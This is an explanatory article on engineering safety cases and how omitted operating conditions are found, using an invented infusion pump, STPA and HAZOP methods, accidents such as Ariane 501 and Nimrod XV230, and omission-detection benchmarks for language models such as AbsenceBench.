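# Can language models detect missing operating conditions in engineering safety arguments?

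## What a safety argument contains and how an operating condition can be missing from it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies write safety cases for reactors, aircraft, railways, cars and medical devices, often because a regulator wants to see one before the system goes into service. The practice grew out of industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. "Assurance case" is a broader term that also covers arguments about security and reliability.

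A safety argument depends heavily on what its "stated use" and "stated environment" include. An operating condition is any circumstance in which the system must stay safe: an environment, a load, a mode, a kind of user, or a phase of normal use or of a failure. If the author overlooks one, the argument can be wrong even when it is well organized and supported by evidence. Catching such omissions is part of a reviewer's job. The question is whether a language model can also notice a condition that the argument doesn't mention.

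Two parties normally review a safety case. The organisation that develops the system prepares the case and reviews it first, and a certification authority then decides whether to accept it (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, *LLMs as Judges*, 2025, following the safety engineer Tim Kelly). For hospital drug pumps in the United States, that authority is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), an FDA guidance document without legal force, recommends that manufacturers submit their information on a new pump as a safety case. The case should show that the pump deals adequately with the hazards of its intended use within its environment of use.

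The authority's reviewers usually know the system less well than its developers do, and they have a lot to read. Yu and colleagues mention that a safety case for an air traffic control system may run past 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. Reviewers can spend much of their effort working out what the argument is, and then comment on its presentation instead of its content.

### The parts of the argument

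Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is the most widely used way of drawing these arguments. It came out of the University of York in the early 1990s, and a working group of the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a non-profit company registered in England, now maintains the definition. The current one is SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021), with six core elements and a marker:

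- A goal (a rectangle) is a claim.
- A strategy (a parallelogram) explains how a claim follows from the claims beneath it.
- A solution (a circle) is a reference to an item of evidence, such as a test report.
- A context element gives information that a reader needs in order to interpret a claim or a strategy, or points to a document that holds it.
- An assumption (an oval with an A) is a statement that the author deliberately leaves without support.
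- A justification (an oval with a J) gives the author's reason for a claim, its wording or a choice of strategy.
- The undeveloped marker (a hollow diamond under a goal or strategy) means that the author has not carried that line of argument further.

Arrows with solid heads run from a claim down to whatever supports it. Arrows with hollow heads connect claims and strategies to their contexts, assumptions and justifications.

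Most operating conditions are stated in the context elements, which set the scope of a claim. In an insulin pump example, SCSC attaches one context element to the top part of the argument for the types of patient and environments of use, and another for the list of credible hazards. Some conditions are stated in the top goal, as when the claim is that a press is safe to operate in one named plant. Others appear only in the test reports that the solutions reference, and not in the diagram.

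Two features of the notation make a missing condition easy to overlook. First, a context applies to the whole argument beneath it, so the author writes it only once. Someone reading a claim five levels down cannot tell from that claim alone whether the author considered battery power and dismissed it or never considered it. Second, GSN allows an author to assume completeness. In one of SCSC's own examples, a strategy of arguing that every hazard has been eliminated has the assumption "All credible hazards have been identified" attached. This puts the most doubtful statement in the argument into the one element that needs no evidence. SCSC states that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that the argument is true.

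### A pump on a ward

*Towards an Assurance Case Practice for Medical Devices* (Weinstock and Goodenough, 2009) works through the argument for an imaginary infusion pump, a device that feeds drugs into a patient's bloodstream at a controlled rate. The running example here is a simpler invented pump, modelled on that one. It gives painkiller when the patient presses a button, and its manufacturer argues that it is safe for use on a hospital ward on mains power.

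According to the system description, a nurse programs the dose and an eight-minute lockout interval, during which the pump ignores further presses. An internal battery takes over if the mains supply fails. The pump stores the time of the last dose in memory, which is erased if the pump loses all power.

In structured prose, the written form of a GSN diagram, indentation does the work of the arrows. A fragment of the manufacturer's argument might read:

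- Goal G1: The pump is acceptably safe for patient-controlled pain relief on an adult ward.
  - Context C1: The pump stands beside the bed and runs on mains power.
  - Context C2: System description.
  - Assumption A1: A trained nurse programs the pump.
  - Strategy S1: Argue over each hazard on the hazard list.
    - Context C3: Hazard list: overinfusion, underinfusion, air in the line.
    - Justification J1: The list comes from the manufacturer's hazard analysis.
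    - Goal G2: Overinfusion is mitigated.
    - Goal G3: Underinfusion is mitigated.
      - Goal G4: An alarm sounds within one minute of a blockage in the line.
        - Solution Sn1: Test report for the blocked-line alarm.
    - Goal G5: Air in the line is mitigated. (Undeveloped)

### Four kinds of gap

The fragment has at least four gaps, ordered below by how much information each gives a reviewer for finding it, from most to least. This ordering is a working scheme, not taken from any standard, for comparing experiments that would otherwise look alike.

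An *unsupported claim* is a claim that the argument states but gives no evidence for. For example, goal G2, "Overinfusion is mitigated", has nothing beneath it. A reviewer can see this from the argument alone, without knowing anything about pumps. G5 also has nothing beneath it, but the author acknowledges this with the undeveloped marker.

An *omission against a list* is a condition that a standard, template or checklist requires and the argument leaves out. Suppose the regulator's checklist requires a test of every alarm, including the one for a low battery. The fragment includes a test of the blocked-line alarm but does not mention a low-battery alarm. A reader can find this omission by checking the argument against the checklist, but rereading the argument alone will not help much because nothing in it looks unfinished. FDA's guidance can serve as such a list, with sections on hazard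 analysis, performance testing, labelling, alarms and safety control mechanisms.

An *omission derivable from the design* is a condition that is on no list but follows from the system description. One example is the pump restarting after its battery has died. The mains supply fails, the battery takes over and runs flat, and a nurse finds a working socket two minutes after the patient's last dose. The pump's memory is now empty. It has no record of that dose, so the lockout does not apply, and the next press of the button delivers painkiller six minutes early. Each step follows from the three facts in the system description, but the reviewer has to put them together and think of recovery as a phase of the failure. The manufacturer could repair G2 without fixing this problem, because a report showing that the lockout works on continuous power would give "Overinfusion is mitigated" its evidence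 but would not cover the restart.

An *omission outside the documents* is a condition that nothing given to the reviewer mentions or implies. For example, a hospital may transfer a patient by air ambulance with the pump still attached. Air pressure, vibration and electrical interference all differ from those on the ward, and the crew member looking after the pump may never have seen the model. The reviewer cannot infer this use from the fragment or the system description, and has to know that hospitals use pumps this way. FDA's list covers altitude, water and electromagnetic interference, but only for pumps that the manufacturer intends for transport or ambulatory use. The maker of a ward pump can therefore skip the item in good faith.

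Logically, the air ambulance is not a gap in the argument, because context C1 limits the claim to the bedside. But an author can make almost any safety claim true by narrowing it, and SCSC warns reviewers about this with the example of a system that is safe on Tuesdays. Whether C1 is a fair limit depends on how likely hospital staff are to take the pump off the ward. This matters when measuring any reviewer, human or machine, because two reasonable experts could disagree about whether the same objection about helicopters is a discovery or a false alarm.

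One of the most common ways authors omit operating conditions is by arguing from requirements instead of from hazards. Weinstock and Goodenough give the example of a requirement that a pump on battery power must raise its alarms at least ten and at most fifteen minutes before the battery runs out. A manufacturer can test this thoroughly, with new and worn batteries and with different electrical loads, and show that the pump complies. The tests do not show whether ten minutes is long enough for a nurse to arrive in every clinical setting, or whether anyone will hear the alarm over the other equipment in the room. They also do not show the reason for the upper limit, which is that a caregiver may ignore an alarm that comes too early.

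Weinstock and Goodenough's remedy is to start the argument from the hazard and work down to the requirement. The pump's safety depends partly on controlling underinfusion. A dead battery causes underinfusion, and a timely warning to a caregiver addresses that cause. The ten-minute figure appears only after these steps, alongside separate claims that the interval suits the clinical setting and that people will notice the alarm. The argument now covers the clinical setting, which the requirement alone leaves out. This is good advice, but it only works for hazards someone has already identified. They note that a pump on a top-heavy stand could fall on the patient, but leave that hazard out of their example because the example concerns the pump's programming.

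### What a reviewer is supposed to do

SCSC describes review in four steps. Each depends on the one before, and the later ones take more thought and more knowledge of the field.

1. *Argument comprehension.* The reviewer identifies the claims, strategies, assumptions, context and evidence.
2. *Well-formedness checks.* The reviewer looks for structural errors: circular arguments, fragments connected to nothing, claims without support, evidence without a role.
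3. *Expressive sufficiency checks.* The reviewer asks whether the author has explained enough for a reader to understand the argument, and may demand more context before going on.
4. *Argument criticism and defeat.* The reviewer asks whether the premises, taken together, are strong enough for the conclusion.

Goal G2 fails at the second step. SCSC remarks that software may be able to do some of the checking at this step, since it concerns only the form of the argument. A far simpler program than a language model might also report the missing solution under G2, so this finding should count as only weak evidence that a language model can notice missing conditions.

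The third step covers missing context only when the reader can't understand the argument without it. The pump fragment is easy to understand even though it doesn't mention restarting.

Coverage is the first of six qualities that SCSC asks a reviewer to weigh in the fourth step. It means the extent to which the argument and evidence cover the conclusion. SCSC's example is a conclusion about all hazards with evidence for only some of the *known* hazards. Read strictly, a coverage check compares the argument and evidence with a list. It would miss the restart, because neither C3 nor anything else mentions restarting.

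After the four steps, SCSC adds an audit of the evidence. A reviewer should check that the cited evidence exists and supports the claims, and should also consider whether facts left out of the case would challenge it. SCSC considers looking for omitted facts one of the hardest parts of the work because it is open-ended, and says a reviewer needs "extensive domain knowledge" to know that something is missing. Engineers can search systematically using STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) or HAZOP (the hazard and operability study), for example, but these are methods for analysing a system, and a reviewer often has only the argument.

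### Defeaters, and arguments built from doubts

A *defeater* is a doubt or counter-argument that would weaken or overturn a claim in a safety case. In much of the research on language models as reviewers, researchers ask the models for defeaters.

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, in *Eliminative Induction* (2013), take their definitions from the philosophy of defeasible reasoning, the study of conclusions that new information can overturn. Their example is the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. A *rebutting* defeater is a counter-example to the claim: Tweety is a penguin. An *undercutting* defeater leaves the premise standing and puts the step to the conclusion in doubt: Tweety does belong to a species that flies, but is still a juvenile. (They have a third type, the undermining defeater, which attacks the evidence or premise: Tweety is really a bat.)

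For the pump, a record of a patient receiving two doses within eight minutes would rebut "Overinfusion is mitigated". The undercutting defeater applies to strategy S1. Even if the manufacturer has dealt with every hazard on the list, the pump may be unsafe because the list may be incomplete. Missing operating conditions usually affect an argument this way, leaving every premise true but the conclusion in doubt. However, definitions vary, so counts of defeaters by type may not be comparable across papers. SCSC, for example, uses "rebuttal" and "undercutting" differently in its advice on review and its advice on drawing challenges, and admits the inconsistency.

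Recent definitions of defeaters are broad. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) traces them to infeasible requirements, incorrect assumptions, incomplete evidence, contextual gaps and unforeseen interactions between systems. One of its examples involves an operating condition: wind shear or turbulence higher up could undermine the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind. But an objection that a test report is out of date is also a defeater, so a model may produce many valid defeaters without identifying a missing operating condition.

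In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe how a developer or assessor who suspects a flaw in a safety case can attach a doubt, called a defeater, to the relevant part of the diagram. The doubt might be that a breakdown into sub-claims has overlooked some cases. The software then treats that part, and every claim that depends on it up to the top claim, as unsupported, and somebody has to investigate. If the doubt proves right, the engineers change the argument, and perhaps the system, or accept the flaw as a small enough remaining risk. A doubt that proves wrong can stay in the file as a note for the next reviewer who has the same worry. Defeaters are meant to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency of people building a safety case to see only what supports it.

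In *eliminative argumentation*, the writer lists the reasons why a claim might be false and removes them one at a time, and confidence in the claim grows with each removal. Goodenough and colleagues apply this to the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. The evidence is an expert review that found no ambiguities and a set of logs that show no user errors. They find six reasons for doubt, which are that the experts may have reviewed an out-of-date design, the experts may have reviewed it badly, the logs may be inaccurate, there may have been too few trials, the users may have been atypical, and the conditions of use may have been atypical. Their argument removes four. They write the result as 4|6, "four out of six", and call it a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon. It is a count of doubts removed, not a fraction, and has little or nothing to do with how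 probable it is, in the ordinary sense, that the claim is true. They are interested in the doubts that remain, and the two that remain here, about the users and the conditions of use, both concern operating conditions.

So the method gives a missing condition a place in the argument once somebody has thought of it, but does not find the condition. A score of 6|6 would mean only that the author had answered the six doubts identified, and there could be a seventh that nobody had raised. A later talk, *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015), describes an eliminative argument as one that identifies all sources of doubt. Taken literally, nobody can do this, and the earlier paper concedes that further doubts are always possible. Bloomfield and colleagues compare the systematic search for defeaters to hazard analysis and expressly leave it for separate work. A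 language model looks attractive for that search.

A reviewer can also appear to identify a missing condition without doing so. Viger (2025), in *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, contrasts two objections to the safety case for a car's adaptive cruise control. The first is that some unconsidered factor might undermine one of the case's claims. The second is that the case does not consider incorrect sensor inputs, so the test objectives behind a particular claim are incomplete. The first objection is useless because it is true of every safety case. A fair test must therefore require the reviewer to name the specific missing condition.

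### What it means to prompt a model for a review

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that responds to text with fluent text. Prompting it to review a safety case means giving it written instructions and some or all of the argument, then treating its reply as a reviewer's comments. For example, in *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) gave a model one claim at a time and instructed it to act as an expert safety analyst and find all the distinct defeaters for each claim.

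The task depends on what the prompt includes. If a model receives the pump fragment and the system description, it can infer the restart problem from them. If it receives only goal G1, the restart problem becomes an omission outside the documents, and the model can find it only by using what it learned about pumps in training. Similarly, whether the model can find the missing alarm test from the documents depends on whether the prompt includes the checklist. The air ambulance is outside the documents in either case, but a model trained on a large share of the world's medical and engineering writing may well have read about pumps in helicopters.

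## How engineers search for missing conditions, and what accidents show they missed

Engineers usually look for dangerous conditions before anyone writes the safety argument, using methods meant to make the search more systematic. In most of these methods, analysts ask a fixed set of questions about each part of the system description. The hazard list in the pump argument (context C3) would normally come from such an analysis, so a condition the analysts miss will usually be missing from the argument too.

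### Twelve cells for one pump command

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a problem of control. An accident can happen because a part breaks or because a working controller gives the wrong command for the situation. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

The analyst begins by listing losses and hazards. A loss is anything the people concerned find unacceptable, such as a patient's death. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Two hazards are enough for the pump: delivering more painkiller than is safe, and delivering too little to a patient in pain. A flat battery does not belong on this list because it is a possible cause of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas leave causes out at this stage because naming some early makes the less obvious ones easier to overlook.

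Next, engineers draw the control structure, a diagram of which people and components command which others, and what information comes back. In this diagram, the nurse programs the pump, the pump's controller runs the motor, and the controller receives button presses and sensor readings.

In the third step the analyst takes each command and asks how it could be unsafe. There are four ways:

- The controller does not give the command when it is needed.
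- The controller gives the command when it is dangerous.
- The command comes too early, too late or out of order.
- The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

None of these can be judged without context. An aircraft's automatic brake command is right during landing but dangerous during takeoff. Engineers would not have built in a command that was dangerous in every context.

The pump's command is "start infusion", and the motor runs for as long as the command lasts. With three contexts (mains power, battery power and a restart after total power loss) the analyst has twelve cells to fill:

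| Context | Not given | Given | Wrong time or order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mains power | The lockout is over, the patient presses, and no dose comes | A dose starts within eight minutes of the last one | A dose starts before the nurse has finished programming | The motor runs past the programmed dose |
| Battery power | The lockout is over, the patient presses, and no dose comes | A dose starts within eight minutes of the last one | A dose starts long after the press | The motor stops partway through a dose |
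| Restart after power loss | The pump refuses every dose after the restart | A dose starts within eight minutes of one given before the power failed | A dose starts before a nurse has checked the settings | An interrupted dose runs again in full |

The restart problem from the pump's system description is in the bottom row, under "Given". The analyst finds it by filling in a box, without needing a sudden insight about empty memory. The last box in that row contains a problem that the earlier discussion of the pump did not mention.

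But the table has a bottom row only because somebody thought of that context. Without it, the other eight cells would still be full and the table would look finished. A missing column would be much easier to spot, because anyone who knows STPA expects four types of unsafe command, which Leveson and Thomas call "provably complete". Contexts can involve the weather, the state of the equipment, earlier actions or the settings of the command itself, and there is no fixed number of them. An analyst who copied the contexts from the pump argument, in which the pump is beside the bed on mains power, would have only one row.

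Adding every context isn't practical either. Suppose the analyst also distinguishes three people who might press the button (patient, nurse and visitor) and two places (ward and ambulance). That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 contexts and 72 cells for a single command. Analysts have to merge some contexts and skip others, and each merger is a judgement that a reviewer may never see.

Two of Leveson and Thomas's rules help a little. First, analysts may not strike out a cell just because a safeguard exists, so the restart stays in the table even though a low-battery alarm ought to bring a nurse in time. Second, if an unsafe command leads to none of the listed hazards, the analyst should suspect that the list is incomplete. The second rule can help analysts find a forgotten hazard but not a forgotten context, because an analyst who forgets the context never writes down the unsafe command that would trigger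 the rule.

The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. The erased memory, for instance, explains the early dose after a restart. Scenarios also cover safe commands that the equipment does not carry out. For example, the controller may correctly withhold a dose, but the drug still runs down the line under gravity. This step has had less structure than the third. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal pattern for scenarios, partly to help beginners who get stuck and partly so that reviewers can check a set of scenarios for gaps.

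### Guide words, declared domains and physical layout

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry, starts from the intended behaviour of each part of a process. A team combines a quantity, such as flow or temperature, with guide words to describe possible deviations from that behaviour. For the drug line, "no flow" could mean a blockage or a dead battery, "more flow" could mean a motor fault, and "reverse flow" could mean blood backing up into the line. The team then asks what could cause each deviation, what would follow and what protection exists.

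A competent team would find the dead battery this way. Finding the restart depends on someone asking about flow during recovery, perhaps by applying the guide words to start-up as a separate stage. The guide words are fixed, like STPA's four columns, but the team chooses which stages to apply them to.

Leveson and Thomas class HAZOP with the older methods that explain accidents as chains of failures, and claim that tools built on their own model can include everything the older methods find. Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, describe an accident in which no component failed. A spacecraft's landing legs had sensors to detect touchdown. Extending the legs produced false signals, which the software requirements did not mention. The software was not supposed to be running yet, but the engineers had started it early to spread the load on the processor. The software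 registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

This is a good argument that looking only for broken parts is not enough. However, it concerns what a method *can* express. Comparing what teams find would require similar teams to analyse the same system in the same time with different methods. The landing leg case also depends on the analyst including "legs extending" as a context.

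Developers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle may drive itself. It typically covers road types, speeds, weather, lighting and traffic. Developers can go through a standard taxonomy of such conditions and decide on each, so they can find many omissions by checking against the list. But the domain mostly describes the vehicle's surroundings. A car that has just hit someone on a dry city street at a permitted speed may still be inside its domain, and nothing in a list of road and weather conditions would lead a developer to analyse the minute after a collision separately.

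Engineers also find conditions by examining the layout of the machine. ASEMS Online's *Zonal Hazard Analysis*, part of British defence guidance, describes how to examine where components are located and what dangers result. A fuel pipe and a hot air duct may each be acceptable on its own diagram but dangerous in the same compartment. AAPWG, a British working group on ageing aircraft, warns that modifications or changes of use may have invalidated earlier zonal analyses, and that many aircraft entered service before the technique was established.

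### Ariane 501 and the missing trajectory

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence on 4 June 1996. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in software reused from Ariane 4.

Ariane 5 had two inertial reference units, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement. Each unit also ran an alignment routine that produces meaningful results only while the rocket is on the pad. On Ariane 4, this routine kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode so that, if the countdown stopped in the last few seconds, the crew could restart it without repeating an alignment that takes 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different preparation sequence and did not need this feature, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked. The routine therefore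 ran for roughly the first 40 seconds of flight.

Early in its flight, Ariane 5 builds up much more horizontal velocity than Ariane 4. The routine calculated a number related to that velocity and tried to convert it into a 16-bit signed integer, but the number exceeded the format's maximum of 32,767. The unit reported an error and shut itself down, as its specification required. The backup unit, which ran identical software, had shut down for the same reason one 72-millisecond cycle earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

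The engineers had identified seven variables at risk of this kind of overflow but, under pressure to keep the processor's workload below 80%, protected only four. They left the other three unprotected because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values small. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

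The kind of gap therefore depends on which documents a reviewer had. For a reviewer with only the unit's specification, the new trajectory was an omission outside the documents, but a patient reviewer with the planned trajectory, the old alignment requirement and the code could have derived the overflow from the design. The source code contained no justification for leaving the three variables unprotected, and the volume of documentation hid the decision from outside reviewers.

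Testing could have caught it too. If the supplier had fed the unit simulated signals for the predicted flight, the failure would have appeared on the ground. The programme later simulated complete flights, but with software stand-ins for both inertial units. It had planned to include the real electronics and software, but dropped that plan in 1992.

The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board credits the reviewers, who included outside experts and all the major partners, with resolving thousands of problems. But they did not fully analyse the software's limits or realise that the tests could not expose them, and the Board counts the review process as a contributory factor in the failure. It also says that suppliers of critical devices should have to declare the devices' operating limits. In GSN, such a limit would be a context element on the claim that the device works. If the supplier had stated a limit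 on horizontal velocity, reviewers would only have had to compare it with the velocity expected on Ariane 5.

### Nimrod XV230 and the hazard left open

Nimrod XV230, a British reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry, which produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, which appears in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, leaves no doubt that the ignition source was a duct carrying very hot air through a compartment beside a fuel tank. The fuel most likely came from an overflow during air-to-air refuelling.

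The danger had built up in stages. The manufacturer fitted the original duct in about 1969, added more hot-air equipment in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Refuelling in flight was a new mode of use, and JPT's *Risk management* explains that it gave fuel a new way to escape, because pressure relief valves on the tank could now open in the air. An analysis of the duct that left out this mode would have had to rely on leaking pipes as the source of fuel. Leaks were also a known problem, but the Ministry of Defence had failed to recognise their risk fully for around two decades, according to FlightGlobal's report on the earlier military board of inquiry.

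The manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team prepared a safety case between 2001 and 2005. They listed the risk of fire from the duct as hazard H73, but BAE Systems left it "Open" and "Unclassified". It left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and did not disclose the scale of this to its customer at the handover meetings. The project team later rated H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, the team's former leader has since said that the team graded an explosion in that compartment as "improbable" and should have graded it higher.

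H73 was therefore closer to an unsupported claim than to a missing condition, and a reviewer could have found it by reading. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The refuelling overflow was harder to find, but someone who considered the refuelling equipment and the hot duct together could have derived it from the design. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified both dangers and prevented the loss. The people involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of successful flying was "safe anyway", and treated the safety case as paperwork.

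People whom nobody asked also knew some of what was missing. In a speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that no operators or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped to draw up the safety case, and that very few knew it existed. The safety case also described the aircraft as designed, leaving out the effects of age. The British military has since tried to make some of these checks routine. The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) manual *MASSC Issue 3* contains a checklist for an aircraft's operating context and a chapter on pitfalls that draws on the Nimrod case.

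### The Cruise robotaxi after the collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car hit her too. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet underneath it before its final stop. These facts come from a report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed with a California regulator.

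The engineering consultancy Exponent investigated the technical causes. Its main finding, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), was that the car detected and tracked the pedestrian correctly but then misclassified the collision as a side impact. That classification led the car to pull over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that the car failed to detect where the pedestrian was and misjudged its own position. The two accounts are consistent if the car lost track of her at or after the impact.

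The unsafe command is easy to describe in STPA terms: the car commands a pullover while a person is underneath it. An engineer would build in this command because pulling over after a minor bump gets the car out of traffic. An analyst who didn't consider what could happen after the collision would leave the case of a person under the car out of the analysis.

Cruise's engineers may not have lacked that row. They may have considered a trapped pedestrian and relied on a collision detector that then judged the collision wrongly. Quinn Emanuel investigated what Cruise told regulators and expressly left the company's safety processes to people with engineering expertise. Koopman (2024), an academic analysis of the crash, describes Exponent's 86-page report as redacted. The accident clearly involves a phase of a failure, but it's weak evidence that anyone left that phase out of a written argument.

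### What the accidents cannot tell about human reviewers

These cases are a poor guide to how well people find missing conditions, because inquiries study the omissions that ended in disaster and not the ones that reviewers caught in time. The thousands of problems that the Ariane reviewers handled do not appear in any accident statistics. For a real system, nobody can calculate a reviewer's recall (the share of the real omissions that the reviewer finds), because nobody has a full list of the omissions.

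One partial way round this is capture-recapture, which ecologists use to estimate animal populations and software engineers have used to estimate the defects left in a program. Suppose two teams separately search the pump design for dangerous conditions. Team A finds 20 and team B finds 15, and 10 of these appear on both lists. Team B has found half of team A's conditions. If B is equally good at finding all the others, its 15 conditions are half of the total, and the total is 30. As a formula:

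estimated total = (A's finds × B's finds) ÷ finds in common = (20 × 15) ÷ 10 = 30

The teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 conditions between them, so an estimated five remain. On that estimate, team A's recall is 20 out of 30, or 67%, and team B's is 50%.

These estimates assume independence, meaning that team B is no more likely to find a condition team A has found than any other. That is rarely true of engineers. For example, the pump might really have 60 dangerous conditions, including 30 that no hospital engineer would think of, such as the air ambulance. If both teams search only the familiar 30 and get the same results as above, they cannot tell from those results that they share a blind spot. The formula still gives a total of 30, which leaves five to find, but 35 actually remain and team A's recall is 33%.

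Experimental evidence suggests that people working separately make the same mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported on 27 versions of one program, which students at two universities had written independently. The versions failed together on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Ariane's two inertial units are the extreme case, since the backup was an exact copy. Teams with different specialisms can instead make the estimate too high. If A is a team of electrical engineers and B a team of nurses, they may have only three conditions in common, and the formula gives an absurd total of 100.

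The estimate also depends on what counts as a match. Judges may disagree, for example, about whether "battery runs flat" is the same condition as "pump restarts after the battery runs flat". If a lenient judge finds 12 matches instead of 10, the estimated total falls from 30 to 25, with two conditions left to find. False alarms can also raise the estimate, from 22.5 to 30 if five of A's 20 items are mistakes that B did not make. An experimenter who compares a model's list with an expert's has to make the same decisions about matches and false alarms.

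So a fair human baseline has to use the same documents, time limit and judge as the model's score. A model that finds 40% of the omissions in a safety case may do worse than an experienced reviewer or much better, and we can't tell which from the Ariane and Nimrod inquiries. The Nimrod case does show that the comparison should include reviewers as they actually behave, even those who don't read the report.

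### Does arguing for safety make people miss things?

Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, has a more general objection to safety cases. She says that asking engineers to argue that a system is safe invites confirmation bias, whereas in a hazard analysis they look for ways the system could cause harm. On her view, the people who most need to think of the missing condition are writing a document that gives them no reason to look for it.

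Haddon-Cave found something similar in military safety cases, which argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why it might not be, and tended to become self-fulfilling prophecies. The speech extends the warning to GSN diagrams, whose top goal already states the conclusion. Elaborate diagrams can also give the people who make and read them false confidence. Auditors did not necessarily correct these problems. A former railway inspector told the inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

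Yet Haddon-Cave calls safety cases "invaluable" and wants to keep them. He proposes renaming them "risk cases", having the armed forces write them in-house, and giving front-line operators and maintainers a major role. A risk case should claim that the risks are under control, since no system is absolutely safe. Tim Kelly, one of the main developers of GSN, also accepts much of the criticism. One of the common traps he lists is an imbalance of skills, in which an organisation has people who can build a safety case but nobody to challenge its assumptions. The defeaters that Bloomfield and colleagues recommend are another remedy.

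The defenders therefore accept that the bias exists but deny that the format makes it unavoidable. They have a point that Nimrod is weaker evidence against safety cases than it looks, because people who already believe an aircraft is safe can fill in an STPA table just as carelessly, and no method works if an adviser signs without reading. But the proposed remedies are not equally effective. A maintainer who has seen fuel running down the outside of the aircraft might identify a missing context, as might a reviewer whose only task is to attack the argument, but renaming the document will not help. An experiment could settle the dispute by giving similar engineers the same design, asking half to argue that it is safe and half to find out how it could kill someone, and counting the conditions each group lists.

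## Experiments that delete known information and test whether a model notices

Experimenters can measure a reviewer's recall by deleting facts from a complete document, because they then have a full list of what is missing, which they lack for a real system. If they delete ten facts and the reviewer reports four of them, recall is 40%. They can also measure the false alarm rate by counting how often the reviewer reports a gap in the complete document.

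Three groups of researchers have deleted known information from poems, number sequences, computer code, medical notes and word lists, then tested whether models detected the omissions. None of them used safety cases, so their scores are weak evidence of how many missing conditions a model would find in a drug pump's safety argument. The experiments do show whether omissions are harder for models to detect than errors, and which ways of prompting improve detection.

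### Extra text is easier to find than missing text

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 language models a complete document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines missing, and told them to list the missing lines. The 4,302 tests use poems, sequences of numbers, and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program set out line by line. The poetry prompt describes a student who has recited a poem from memory and wants to know which lines they skipped.

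Recall alone would be a bad score here, because a model could get 100% by copying out the whole original. Fu and colleagues therefore used F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the reported lines that really are missing:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect answer scores 100%. Some of the results were:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
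|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

These scores are poor, since a short program could do the task perfectly by comparing the two files. In a follow-up with three of the models, scores on the poems and numbers tended to be lower when fewer lines were missing. That is discouraging for safety reviews, because a good safety case may lack only one or two conditions.

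The same three models were much better at finding added lines than missing ones. When the researchers scattered text from Harry Potter through the documents, the models scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code changes. Their scores on missing lines were 56.9% lower on average. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because a sentence about Harry Potter stands out in code more than an ordinary mistake would.

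The scores are also old. The undated website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* still lists Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025, in the top four places, each with and without reasoning. A current model that can run code could write a file-comparison program, so a high score today would not prove much about its ability to notice omissions.

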